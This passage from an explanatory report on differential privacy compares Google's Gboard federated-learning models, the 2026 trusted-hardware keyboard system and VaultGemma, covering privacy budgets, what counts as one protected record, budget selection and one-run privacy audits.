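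In Xu and colleagues' system, each phone has to round its clipped update because the protocol works on whole numbers. Rounding can slightly increase the update's norm, so the noise must account for the increase.

The server still sees the exact sum before adding noise, so people have to trust it to follow the protocol. As of 2024, Google used secure aggregation for only two of the models, those for Spanish in Spain and English in the United States. For the others, the server could in principle read individual updates.

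Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, report one of the few published attacks on a deployed system's model. They recovered with high accuracy the words a user types on Gboard, and could also reconstruct their order. Averaging over small batches and adding local noise did not prevent the attack.

### The 2026 keyboard system

Google has since changed who can see the data. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of gradients. The server processes the data inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that the operator cannot read and that can prove which program they are running. A key-management service running in the same kind of hardware releases the decryption keys only to programs named in a policy that Google publishes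 before the upload.

Outsiders can read the program and check how it adds noise. A sample policy sets a fixed limit on the total privacy loss, ρ = 0.58, which the program itself enforces. After a crash, the key service does not let the program restart from any point before the last published result, because if it repeated a round with fresh noise, an observer could average the two results and remove some of the noise.

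Collecting the uploads first lets the program spread each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. For an English model with 5,000 rounds, this reduced the maximum number of contributions per phone from eight to three. The noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 did about as well on typing speed and corrections as the production model with ρ = 0.641. Daly and colleagues describe its privacy budget as three times smaller. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε falls only from about 8.3 to 4.7, because it grows roughly with the square root of ρ. Both models are private, so the comparison does not show how much quality either loses to privacy.

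The stronger protection depends on the hardware, and current trusted execution environments have known security weaknesses. Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million weights. The operator can still see which encrypted uploads enter each round, so the privacy accounting cannot yet use amplification by sampling.

### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a billion-weight language model, with DP-SGD from the start and released it in September 2025. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google trained it centrally, without secure aggregation. Google holds the training text and could see every gradient, while the public sees only the final weights.

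The noise multiplier was 0.61, which would give weak privacy in most of the experiments described so far. It is enough here because the dataset is so large. The 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so even with batches of about 518,000, a given sequence has only about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering each step. The developers first loaded the data in uniform batches, then switched to a form of Poisson sampling that keeps batch sizes fixed by padding or trimming, and used privacy accounting that matches this sampling.

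*VaultGemma* reports a large loss of accuracy. On ARC-E, a set of school science questions, the model scores 51.8%, compared with 71.3% for the non-private Gemma 3 1B and 51.1% for GPT-2. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense sentence completion, the three models score 39.1%, 61.0% and 47.9%, respectively. Privacy does not account for the whole gap to Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older architecture and training recipe.

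### Why equal epsilons can mean different things

The table compares these systems. The ε for the 2026 keyboard model comes from the zCDP formula.

| System | Budget | What counts as one record | Who could see updates before noise | Secure aggregation | Reported effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard models, 2024 | ε = 0.994 to 13.69, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | One user's data | Google's server | Two models | Comparable to or better than earlier models |
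| Gboard English model, 2026 | ρ = 0.215 (ε ≈ 4.7 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰) | One device's data | Approved programs in protected hardware | Replaced by protected hardware | No clear change from the previous private model |
| VaultGemma, 2025 | ε = 2.0, δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One sequence of 1,024 tokens | Google | Not applicable | 51.8% against 71.3% on ARC-E |

VaultGemma protects people much less than the Spanish keyboard model does, despite its lower ε (2 versus 3.42), because its guarantee covers each sequence separately and weakens for anyone whose text fills several. VaultGemma's data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the copies count as separate records. The guarantee weakens to ε = 14 with δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for a text that appears in seven sequences, and it is practically meaningless for someone mentioned on hundreds of web pages.

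Google acknowledges in its *VaultGemma* announcement that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that occurs in many. Google also recommends user-level protection wherever developers can tell which data belongs to which user. They can do this with keyboard data, but usually not with text collected from the web.

### How operators choose a budget

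Xu and Zhang grade their models on the scale in the practitioners' guide by Ponomareva and colleagues. Tier 1, with ε of at most 1, counts as strong protection, and Tier 2, with ε up to about 10, as reasonable protection. Tier 3 covers any larger finite ε, including that of the keyboard model with the weakest guarantee, at ε = 13.69. These tiers are researchers' conventions rather than official limits, and a tier means little unless the operator also states δ, the unit of protection and who sees the data before noise is added.

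Google's keyboard teams first use public data to find the largest amount of noise that still gives a useful model, then add phones to each training round until they reach the target ε or run out of capacity. The difference in ε between Brazil (0.994) and Spain (3.42) therefore partly reflects the number of users in each country, not a judgement that messages from Spain need less protection.

On June 4, 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce ordered the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to protect their publications with techniques from the early 1970s rather than differential privacy. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, expects the order to result in less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. Dwork is a pioneer of differential privacy and so not a neutral observer. The order applies to published statistics and sets no rules for training models.

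### Auditing a model that is too expensive to train twice

Tramèr and colleagues could train 200,000 small models, but a single run of VaultGemma occupied 2,048 specialised chips, so audits of such systems have to work with one run. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and after training guesses which were included. Ignoring δ and random variation, at most 73% of the guesses can be right at ε = 1, and if 85% are right, ε must be at least ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.7.

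*Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) refines this for auditors who can see inside the training run. It fits one bell curve to the scores of the included canaries and another to the scores of the excluded ones, then reports the lowest ε consistent with the uncertainty in both curves. Other researchers have adapted one-run audits to federated learning. The software library used to train VaultGemma also includes auditing tools, according to Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy*.

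For VaultGemma, Google published a memorisation test instead. The developers prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some text. If the samples were independent, the true rate of such matches is probably below about 3 in a million. But an attacker can sometimes detect that a text was in the training data even if the model doesn't reproduce it, so the test doesn't give a lower bound on ε or show how close the true leakage comes to 2.

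Google's reports on its keyboard models focus on privacy accounting and typing tests. By contrast, the developers of a 2020 production model tested it with planted phrases but gave no formal ε.
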